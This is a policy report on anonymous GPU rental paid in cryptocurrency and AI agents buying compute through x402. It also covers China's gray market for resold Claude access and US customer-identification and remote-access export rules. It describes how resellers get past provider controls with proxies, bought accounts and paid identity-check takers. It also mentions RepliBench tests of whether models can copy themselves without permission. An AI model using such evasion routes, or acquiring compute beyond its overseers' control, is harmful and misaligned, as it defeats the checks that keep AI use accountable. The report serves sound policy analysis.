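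According to ConductAtlas, the terms of RunPod, a conventional GPU host, require customers to declare that they are not on a US sanctions list or in an embargoed place, and RunPod may suspend anyone who lies. A dishonest customer can easily make a false declaration, but doing so gives the host grounds to close the account later.

Customers can also choose how to pay separately from which marketplace to use. Akash runs a website called Console where customers pay by credit card in dollars and need no wallet, so the same H100 might be rented first by a cardholder and later by someone paying from an anonymous address. All these descriptions come from the companies themselves, so they show what the companies offer but not how staff treat a suspicious customer.

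### Why card payments bring identity checks

When a cardholder reports a purchase as unauthorized, the bank can take the money back from the merchant, who usually pays a fee as well. A GPU host that loses such a dispute cannot recover the electricity and machine time already used. Renting a server with eight H100s costs $524 a day even at Akash's rates, so a thief with a stolen card number could run up thousands of dollars in charges before the victim opened a statement.

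Hosts paid by card therefore have a reason to check that a new customer is the cardholder, even if no law requires it. They can compare billing addresses, ask for a phone number, limit what new accounts spend or request identification when something looks odd.

Stablecoin payments are final. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, states in its documentation for one payment system that sellers face no chargebacks, the reversals that follow card disputes. A host that accepts only cryptocurrency therefore has much less to lose from a fraudulent customer, so it no longer has its main commercial reason to ask who its customers are. It still has other reasons to ask, because American sanctions apply however the customer pays, and its internet supplier will soon complain if its machines send spam or attack other networks.

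This argument is based on incentives and doesn't measure how many hosts of either kind check their customers. Card screening also checks less than an export-control officer would want. It tests whether the payer may use the card, so it catches thieves but lets through people who willingly pay for someone else, such as the brokers who supplied cards for Claude accounts in Indonesia.

Card checks exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. Someone without a bank account has no card, and a student may live in a country whose banks issue few cards that foreign merchants accept. A journalist working on leaked documents may want to keep the rental out of bank records that her government can read. Other customers don't want to give a passport scan to a small company that might lose it. Business paperwork can also be an obstacle. The rental company io.net claims that corporate sign-up procedures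 have kept smaller teams out of cloud computing, according to the press release *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (The Green Sheet, 2026).

Paying with cryptocurrency keeps a GPU rental out of a bank's records, but a competitor or government that connects an Akash customer's address to a name can see every lease the customer has taken out with that address.

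### Could someone train a frontier model this way?

Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so 10²⁵ is a convenient size to test.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs achieve much less because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 7 million GPU-hours.

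Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, collected the hourly rates below. The last column multiplies them by 7 million.

| Source of the H100s | Dollars per GPU-hour | Cost of the run, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, average | 2.73 | 19 |
| Median of 53 providers | 3.39 | 24 |
| Amazon Web Services | 6.88 | 48 |
| Microsoft Azure, eight-GPU servers | 12.29 | 86 |

Narahari writes for Akash, which has an interest in making large clouds look expensive. But the Akash rate is close to the independent H100 rate of $2.82 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The Amazon and Microsoft rates are list prices that long-term customers seldom pay. The totals exclude staff, failed runs and experiments before the final run, so the real bill would be higher.

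Many companies and every government could afford $19 million. The shortage of machines is a bigger obstacle. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s working continuously. Akash had an average of 334 GPUs of all types available in the first quarter of 2026, with 84 in use, according to TokenPost. Even if all 334 had been idle H100s, the run would have taken almost two and a half years.

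These capacity figures are unreliable. TokenPost gives a utilisation rate of 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent. Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 GPUs for 2025, which is roughly compatible with TokenPost's report that capacity fell by more than half in early 2026. With 1,000 H100s, the run would still take nearly ten months, and Akash said customers were already using 60 percent of its GPUs on average. Other marketplaces may be larger, and io.net calls itself the world's largest decentralised GPU network, so Akash's capacity isn't an upper limit for the whole market.

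Customers may not be able to rent even the machines that are advertised. In *Akash Network*, a review for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they tried to rent a single H200 but could not get any H100 or H200 on the platform. Their requests for gaming cards also went unanswered. The review doesn't prove that Akash's listings are empty today, and other providers had shortages too. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out across the market from February to April 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

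A large training run also needs very fast links within and between servers, because thousands of GPUs repeatedly exchange their results. GPUs that belong to dozens of owners in different cities don't have such links. Methods that let distant machines exchange results less often would ease this requirement, but they would not increase the supply of GPUs. Akash does offer linked clusters for training, but customers have to fill in a form and wait for a quote. A host asked to set aside 3,200 GPUs for three months will probably want a contract with a company it can sue, even if the company pays in cryptocurrency.

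A run of this size would also be hard to hide on Akash's ledger. Customers spent about $253,000 on leases in the first quarter of 2026, so a $19 million run would equal roughly 19 years of spending at that rate. Anyone watching the blockchain would notice, though they might not know who the customer was.

Smaller jobs have none of these problems. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a modest amount of new data, often fits on one GPU or one server, and so does running many of the models that anyone can download. Eight H100s for a day cost $524 and perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thirty-thousandth of the training run. Akash's customers opened 43,540 leases in the first quarter, and revenue averaged under six dollars per new lease. Anonymous payment makes a practical difference for small jobs like these, and a rule triggered only by enormous amounts of computing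 would miss them.

### Software that rents its own machines

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could in principle rent more computing power by itself. Hyperbolic promotes its stablecoin payments partly as a way for agents to manage computing resources without a human. In March 2026, io.net launched a service that it says lets agents rent and run GPU clusters by themselves.

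*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, describes x402 as the most widely used payment system for such purchases. Coinbase developed x402 and gave it to a foundation whose 40 members include Visa and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The name comes from 402, a long-unused web code meaning "payment required".

A program requests something from a server, such as an answer from a model, and the server replies with a price. The program resends the request with a signed authorisation to transfer that amount, usually in the dollar stablecoin USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorisation, the server does the work, and the facilitator records the transfer on the blockchain. The program doesn't need to open an account or enter a card number, so the server's operator can sell to a buyer they have never dealt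 with and keep no identity record beyond a wallet address.

Coinbase runs a facilitator that checks the payer and the recipient against American sanctions lists and other signs of risk before every payment. This can block payments involving an address already linked to a sanctioned person, but a new address has no history to check. Anyone can also run their own facilitator, and Coinbase does not screen payments that go through it.

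Agents have spent very little this way so far. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over the 280 days to June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. They mapped which addresses funded one another and where the money ended up, and found that about 85 percent of payments went from an address to itself or stayed within a group of linked addresses. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and only $188,000 demonstrably reached a service they could name.

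Hodge looked at three blockchains from May 2025 and tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. After he removed payments that did not look like real trade, $25.6 million remained, and 0.6 to 7.5 percent of it seemed to come from agents. His tests treat varying prices as a sign of an agent, so they could miss an agent that keeps buying the same service. TRM's low figures are more believable because it sells monitoring tools and has an interest in the subject seeming urgent. Hodge estimated that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At Akash's average price, that would be enough to rent two to six H100s continuously.

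The amounts may grow, which would worsen a problem Hodge identifies: banks and regulators often look for large single payments, but agents make huge numbers of tiny ones. These payments stay below almost any limit on value but exceed limits on the number of transactions, so controls designed for people can miss a suspicious agent and flag a harmless one. Agents' owners can put their names in public registries, but registration is voluntary and most have not registered.

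In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. Models at the time could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it suggests that identity checks were an obstacle for software as well as for people. A host that sells to any funded cryptocurrency wallet removes that obstacle.

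According to Coinbase's documentation, the only thing an agent needs before it can buy is a funded balance. For now, that money normally comes from a person or a company. Unless the agent earned or stole its coins, the transfer that first funded its wallet may be an investigator's best lead to whoever is responsible for the agent.

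## Resold access to Claude and other American models in China

Anthropic asks customers who they are and sometimes checks the answer against a passport, whereas a GPU host that takes cryptocurrency may never ask. People in China still use Claude, mostly by paying someone who has an account in a country where Anthropic sells it.

### How the trade works

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade for ChinaTalk in May 2026. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The merchants sell the accounts to operators of proxy services, known in China as transfer stations, which run on servers outside China. The operators' customers include programmers, students, professors, companies, and smaller resellers who repackage the access and sell it on the shopping site Taobao.

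Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so if Anthropic closes an operator's accounts, the merchants still have stock and the customers still want Claude. Qian writes that the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

The sellers make little effort to hide. In one ordinary office building in Beijing, six of about 30 tenants sell access to American models, an occupant told the technology news site The Information (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so most proxy services break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's. Qian found that small services usually go unpunished and that the risk of punishment grows as the business does, which gives operators a reason to stay small.

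The security firm Team Cymru scanned the internet for the relay servers that proxy services use and found more than 80,000, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. We can't infer the number of businesses from this count, because most of the servers run one of two free programs that anyone can install, and Qian mentions developers who set up a private relay because they don't trust the commercial ones. In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from a little over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay, so many relays probably serve only a handful of people.

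### Whose name is on the account

Customers usually pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and some pay in stablecoins. Either way the money goes to the operator, so Anthropic's payment and identity records can identify only the account supplier or a recruit, such as the Indonesians whom Cheng interviewed.

Anthropic's usage log shows only the relay. The relay's operator knows far more, because it collects the customers' payments and its server handles their full requests and the answers. But an operator whose business depends on hiding its customers from Anthropic won't volunteer this information.

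The payment apps' records may not help much either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and payments often went to a private person. A Chinese official who looked up such a payment might see only one person sending another a small sum.

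Some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). IANS, an Indian news agency, took this from a South Korean newspaper that drew on The Information, so the claim is third-hand. If it is right, the method closely resembles the use of front companies in the chip cases, since in both a real company signs a real contract but gives a false end user.

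When an operator resells access through a stolen account, the payment and identity records are the victim's. Software identifies itself to a model company with a key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. If a thief copies a firm's key and an operator sells access through it, the firm gets the bill. The firm then has good reason to complain, whereas someone who opened an account for a dollar has none, so stolen keys probably stop working sooner. Team Cymru thinks account sellers may get some of their stock through stolen credentials. Qian reports that accounts bought with stolen cards can also enter the trade, but she could not establish how common they are.

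### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Proxy services usually charge one yuan for usage that would cost a dollar at official rates, according to Qian. One yuan is worth about 15 cents, so the customer saves about 85 percent. Qian puts the savings at 70 to 90 percent overall. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* gives a figure of 93 percent, but it comes from one contributor to an online forum.

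Shared subscriptions could account for much of the discount. Anthropic sells one version of its Max plan for a flat $200 a month, while API customers pay for every request, so a heavy subscriber gets far more usage for the money. An operator who charges 15% of the API price has to sell usage that would cost about $1,330 through the API to recover the $200. The operator can do this by dividing the plan among many customers, if Anthropic's usage limits allow that much.

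Operators can also collect the $5 free credit on new API accounts, buy other people's unused allowances, and exploit discounts meant for universities or large companies. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost them almost nothing.

Customers can also end up with a larger bill despite a low price per unit. Model companies charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. When the operator switches to a different account, the customer pays the full rate for that text again. Operators have to switch often because Anthropic keeps closing their accounts, so Qian finds it hard to tell from outside whether any operators switch to increase the bill.

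The explanation for the low prices with the least evidence is that operators sell their customers' conversations. A log of a programmer working with Claude contains real problems, long chains of reasoning and solutions that a human has checked, which would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. Qian thinks prices as low as a tenth of the official rate depend on this income, but she says nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell logs.

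She did find collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data, but anyone with an ordinary account could have produced them. The latest version of the popular relay software includes a feature for auditing prompts, according to Help Net Security. This means operators can read what customers type, but it isn't evidence that they sell it. An employee of a cloud provider in Russia told the newspaper Vedomosti that Chinese intermediaries charge about 10 percent of the real price and profit from stored conversations, according to UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude*. This is an accusation, and the employee's company may be losing customers to those intermediaries.

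### Which model answers

An operator can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as coming from Claude or GPT-5. The customer sees only the text that comes back, and a weaker model may answer easy questions just as well.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested for this between September and December 2025. They began with papers from two AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code called a commercial language model. Twenty-one of these used an unofficial service. The researchers then searched other public code for the same services, and checked the code they found for more services, until they had 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them.

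They then tested three of the 17, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at each service, which gave 24 combinations to compare with the official versions. None of the models was Claude. The tests of model quality and identity covered only these three services, although Qian describes the study as an audit of 17.

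To identify a model, the researchers sent it a fixed set of questions and compared the style and content of the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, or 46 percent, the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the resemblance was unusually weak. The researchers also tested the method on six connections they had set up themselves, half of which served the advertised model. The method was correct 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged connections that served the advertised model 3 percent of the time.

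Not all of the 11 mismatches look like attempts to save money. Four matched a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 where the smaller GPT-5-mini was advertised. Another four matched small free models from a different developer, as one would expect from a cheating operator. In two of these, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. But the supposed GPT-5 scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one on competition mathematics, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B should do much worse. The test may therefore have detected a real difference but misidentified the model.

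Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy. It answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37 percent through the unofficial services. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but the identity test detected Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have supplied the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering, which would lower their costs. They have not confirmed this. Customers would get poor medical answers in either case, but a test that only identifies the model would not detect reduced reasoning.

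The researchers found no clear relationship between a service's price and the loss of accuracy, though with 24 combinations they could easily have missed a modest one. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

These results are a warning about unofficial services in general, but they can't be used to estimate the share of fakes among the Claude accounts and relays on sale in late 2026. They also make it harder to estimate how much American AI reaches China through this trade, since some customers who think they are using an American model are using a Chinese one.

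### Payments in stablecoins

Chainalysis, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. These 40 also took ordinary money, including payments through WeChat and Alipay, according to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026).

The 100 services are not a random sample, because nobody has a complete list of proxy services to draw from. If they were, the true share would probably lie between 30 and 50 percent. Any survey will more easily find services that advertise than those that sell through private chats, which could bias the result in either direction. A service that wants foreign customers has a reason to advertise stablecoin payments, while one that deals only with friends of friends may prefer tokens or may need only WeChat.

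The figure is also a share of services, not of payments. A service that accepts stablecoins may still receive nearly all its income in yuan. A headline on the Taiwanese site yam News misreported the 40 percent of services as 40 percent of transactions. According to the article, the services mostly receive cryptocurrency through custodial companies or payment processors. These intermediaries hold money for many clients at once, so an observer who sees a payment to one of their addresses may not be able to tell which service earned it.

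Chainalysis also reports that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model. Chainalysis infers the link to China because a public ledger doesn't record the nationality of a wallet's owner, and mistakes in that inference would affect the result. It acknowledges that it cannot confirm from its data why payments rise. A laboratory might be rushing to copy the new model, or thousands of programmers might want to try it. IANS mentions that Chinese scholars and engineers eagerly test new versions of Claude.

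Chainalysis sells tracing software to police forces and banks, so it benefits if readers believe that cryptocurrency is important to this trade and that investigators can trace the payments. The second belief has some merit, because American investigators can read a public ledger without Beijing's help, which they would need to see a WeChat payment. A customer who pays in stablecoins may therefore be easier for them to find than one who pays through WeChat.

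It is unclear whether the US government bars people in China from using tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chainalysis says it does, but Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the ban to the companies that make the models. If only the companies ban it, buying a subscription for someone in Shanghai may break Anthropic's terms without giving a bank any reason to file a suspicious-activity report, unless the buyer pays with a stolen card.

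### A few laboratories or a whole market?

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the messages, according to Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

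OpenAI made a similar accusation to a committee of the House of Representatives, saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal.

The White House followed with a memo on 23 April that alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. The memo referred to tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The government proposed to share information with companies, help them develop good practices and explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. A Lawfare commentary mocked the last proposal as a promise to think about acting.

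Chinese critics dispute whether distillation is wrong. Fudan University (2026) calls it a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to who was distilling Claude and to their use of false accounts.

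Qian accepts that distillation may be happening but thinks Anthropic and the White House misunderstand the proxies, which both describe as something a few laboratories built to extract American technology. She says the laboratories are a small part of a much larger market of people who want a good coding assistant at a low price. The conference papers support her account. Almost a quarter of the projects that Zhang and colleagues first examined used an unofficial service, and most authors in their full collection worked in places such as China, where the companies restrict access. These were researchers running experiments, and many published the service's address in their code.

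Anthropic's account is compatible with such a market, however. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, Anthropic says that one proxy network managed more than 20,000 of the fraudulent accounts, which also carried legitimate requests. A commercial proxy service with one or two very large customers would look much like this. MiniMax would not need to build a network if it could rent one, and 13 million exchanges are still far more than any hobbyist needs. Qian is probably right about who most of the customers are, but the number of customers is weak evidence of who receives most of the valuable output.

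Traffic data does not settle this either. Team Cymru found 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic's API and sent it 58 times as much data as they received. This could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not read the messages. Coding assistants also send far more than they receive, because they resubmit a programmer's files with each question. Someone collecting answers to train a model would, if anything, want long replies.

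By September, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI had issued a joint warning about distillation by Chinese companies. The warning names transfer stations as one of the routes and adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies, according to a summary in thenote.app's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

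The disagreement affects how much Anthropic can achieve by closing accounts. If a few laboratories ran their own proxies, Anthropic could do lasting damage by finding and closing the accounts. But if the laboratories buy from a general market, they can switch to another supplier, and the operator pays to replace the closed accounts.

### What the controls have achieved

Anthropic has added its controls in stages, and sellers have found a way to deal with each one.

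| Control | What it tests | What the market supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Regional blocking | Where a request comes from | Servers in permitted countries |
| Phone and card checks | Whether the customer has a foreign number, card and matching billing address | Phone numbers and cards from intermediaries |
| Ownership rule, September 2025 | Whether companies from an unsupported region own more than half of the customer | Shell companies abroad, reportedly |
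| Photo ID and selfie, April 2026 | Whether a real person matches an identity document | People paid to take the check |

The identity check applies only to some users, and the reseller rules that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in November 2026 are too recent to judge.

Qian argues that each new control has produced a matching form of evasion, and the market for help with identity checks seems to support her. On 8 November, about seven months after Anthropic introduced the photo check, an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with it from 16 online sellers, according to Cheng. Prices started at 65 yuan, or about $10, which adds little to the cost of a $200 subscription, and even less per customer if several share the account.

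Before Anthropic introduced its identity check, sellers had spent years helping people pass similar checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Cheng describes an investor in Beijing who paid 600 yuan for someone else's documents in 2019, and advertisements from 2024 that offered Indonesians less than two dollars to verify an account. One broker who now takes orders for Claude told him that mostly the same people abroad do the work. A member of another team said that villagers it recruited for Claude had verified exchange accounts the year before. This cheap and experienced workforce helps explain why the market adapted so quickly to Anthropic's check.

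In Russia, by comparison, almost no unofficial sellers of foreign AI models operated at the end of 2025, but there were about 50 by August 2026, according to UA.News. Their combined sales were 100 to 150 million roubles a month, against about 700 million for legal providers. These estimates come from GPTunneL, a Russian company that sells access to AI models and so competes with the sellers it was counting. In October, Anthropic restricted many Russian accounts and asked for passports but would not accept Russian ones, which led more users to turn to intermediaries. These checks can't explain the market's growth before August. Some of the intermediaries connect through Chinese proxies.

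The controls also cause problems that the price of a fake verification doesn't reflect. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a small AI company in China and relies on six or seven Claude accounts at a time, told Cheng he had lost nearly 20 to bans. The researcher Macheng Shen lost two, then paid 1,250 yuan, about $190, for a replacement he never managed to open. Some of the Indonesian recruits could not complete their jobs because a card did not work or a face check failed.

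The controls have not kept Claude out of China, but they have limited large discounts to worse service. A customer who wants his own account pays close to the official price. One online shop charged $180 a month for a Claude Max account plus $20 for identity verification, so the first month cost as much as the official $200 plan. The very low prices come from shared proxies, where the customer may get a weaker model and the operator receives a copy of everything the customer types.

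Anthropic's bans may also push customers towards other companies. Liu has added three Google Gemini accounts and said that he might spend more on Gemini if he loses another Claude account. The bans were only part of the reason, because he was also impressed that Gemini had solved a problem that Claude could not. His move from one American model to another would achieve very little for the US government.

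Large operations are easier to expose. According to VPN Central, Anthropic connected the fraudulent accounts to the three laboratories partly through internet addresses and patterns in the payments. Payment records that name the wrong person can therefore still be useful when thousands of accounts share the same pattern. Team Cymru found the relays without knowing who owned them, by scanning for the software they run, and gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies.

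Both methods work best against customers who need a great deal of access. A laboratory that wants millions of answers has to use thousands of accounts, and the more it uses, the more patterns it leaves behind. Qian also worries that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use the same proxies to hide his identity. He might need only a few dozen answers. Anthropic could still notice a dangerous request and close the account, but its records would lead to the person who opened the account, not to the terrorist, who could buy access through another account the same day.

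## American rules on identifying cloud customers

Akash and Anthropic set their own rules for identifying customers. Akash's hardware owners may never learn a customer's name, while Anthropic sometimes asks for a passport. The US government has tried two ways of setting such rules for companies that rent out computing power. A 2024 proposal would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and record how they pay. A separate rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires AI chip suppliers to find out whom a data centre abroad is serving.

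### From hackers to AI developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It was aimed at hackers who rented American servers for short periods, often through foreign resellers, and moved on before investigators could identify them. The order told the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring providers of infrastructure as a service, who rent out computing power and let customers choose the software, to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order itself specified that providers would keep records of the means and source of payment, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses.

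Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the same idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that a cloud company has more control than a chip exporter because it can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time, while an exporter has little control over a chip once it has left the country. Their scheme would cover only customers who used enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and the government would adjust that threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on these customers and report the high-risk ones.

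In October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110 on AI, to require American cloud providers to report when foreigners used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department combined this instruction with an earlier one from President Trump in a proposed rule published on 29 January 2024.

### What the 2024 proposal would record

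A provider would first have to work out which of its customers were foreign. For each foreign customer, and for the beneficial owners if the customer was a company, it would collect:

- a name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet address
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with dates and times

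The provider could verify identity with documents, such as a passport, or by other means, such as comparing the customer's answers with a database. It would write its own procedures to suit its size and risks. These would have to cover how to handle customers it could not verify, including when to refuse or close an account. It would keep the records for two years after the account closed.

An American provider would also have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own identification programmes, and stop dealing with any that did not. This addresses the weakness in the Claude trade, where a reseller stands between the company and the user. But the threat of losing a reseller agreement would not deter a proxy operator that poses as an ordinary customer, because it has no such agreement.

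The report on large training runs would include the foreign customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model for later. Biden's order had provisionally used 10²⁶ operations, ten times the size of the training run priced earlier for the GPU rental market.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training report. Executive Order 13984, from his first term, stayed in place, so Commerce could still finish the customer identification part of the proposal. It does not appear to have done so, and until it does, the proposal does not require American cloud companies to ask customers for their names or keep their wallet addresses.

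### The November 2026 rule

BIS wrote its new rule for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It had restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, but they could apparently still rent the same chips in a neighbouring country. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips as demand in China fell. Some of those chips were probably smuggled onwards, but renting looked legal, so many customers had no need to smuggle.

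John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale sees the unusual credit given to these two bodies as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

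A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in certain countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules. It equals the chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in question.

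The listed places are Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, among them China (including Hong Kong), Russia and Iran. The licence requirement does not apply if the data centre provides the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

**Linked sites.** The limit applies to linked data centres as a whole if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, even if the link is only digital. An operator therefore can't stay under it by dividing a customer's work between two buildings that it runs as one system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to run work for customers from the listed countries separately from other customers' work.

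**Parents and intermediaries.** A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, because the test is where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for users in the listed countries, so if a British firm with no Chinese owner rents GPUs in Malaysia to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, that computing power counts towards the limit, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

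BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than BIS's general guidance, which lets an exporter rely on what the customer tells it if there are no warning signs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in these rules also includes awareness of a high probability.

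A data centre might buy chips to serve local customers, then take on a large Chinese customer two years later. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, so whoever then holds the chips needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement.

Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant", though lawyers at A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect it to include anything above 12 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies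 in the meantime.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. In one of the smuggling cases, Greg Lui allegedly named end users in Malaysia and Singapore because the hardware needed no licence there. A seller in his position would now have to declare the false end user to BIS before shipping, although forged papers could support a licence application too.

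### What fits below the threshold

The number of each chip that a data centre can provide before the rule applies is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's TPP, using the TPP values in National Law Review's table.

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The 758 H100s would fill 95 servers. The limit is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that each customer could have bought per year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the old allowance applied to shipments and the new limit applies to access. BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

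At the 40 percent utilisation assumed earlier, 757 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. A Chinese company could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk, in nearly 13 months without taking the data centre over the limit. Newer chips would not shorten this by much, since TPP already accounts for their speed. Training at 8-bit precision could shorten it considerably, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size in Biden's order, would take more than ten years at 16-bit precision.

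The limit of 757 H100s can hinder a company that wants to compete with the largest American laboratories, but it leaves most other users unaffected. Fine-tuning a model takes a tiny fraction of that number. Akash had an average of 334 GPUs of all types in early 2026. Even if all of them had been H100s and had gone to Chinese customers, they would have amounted to less than half the limit.

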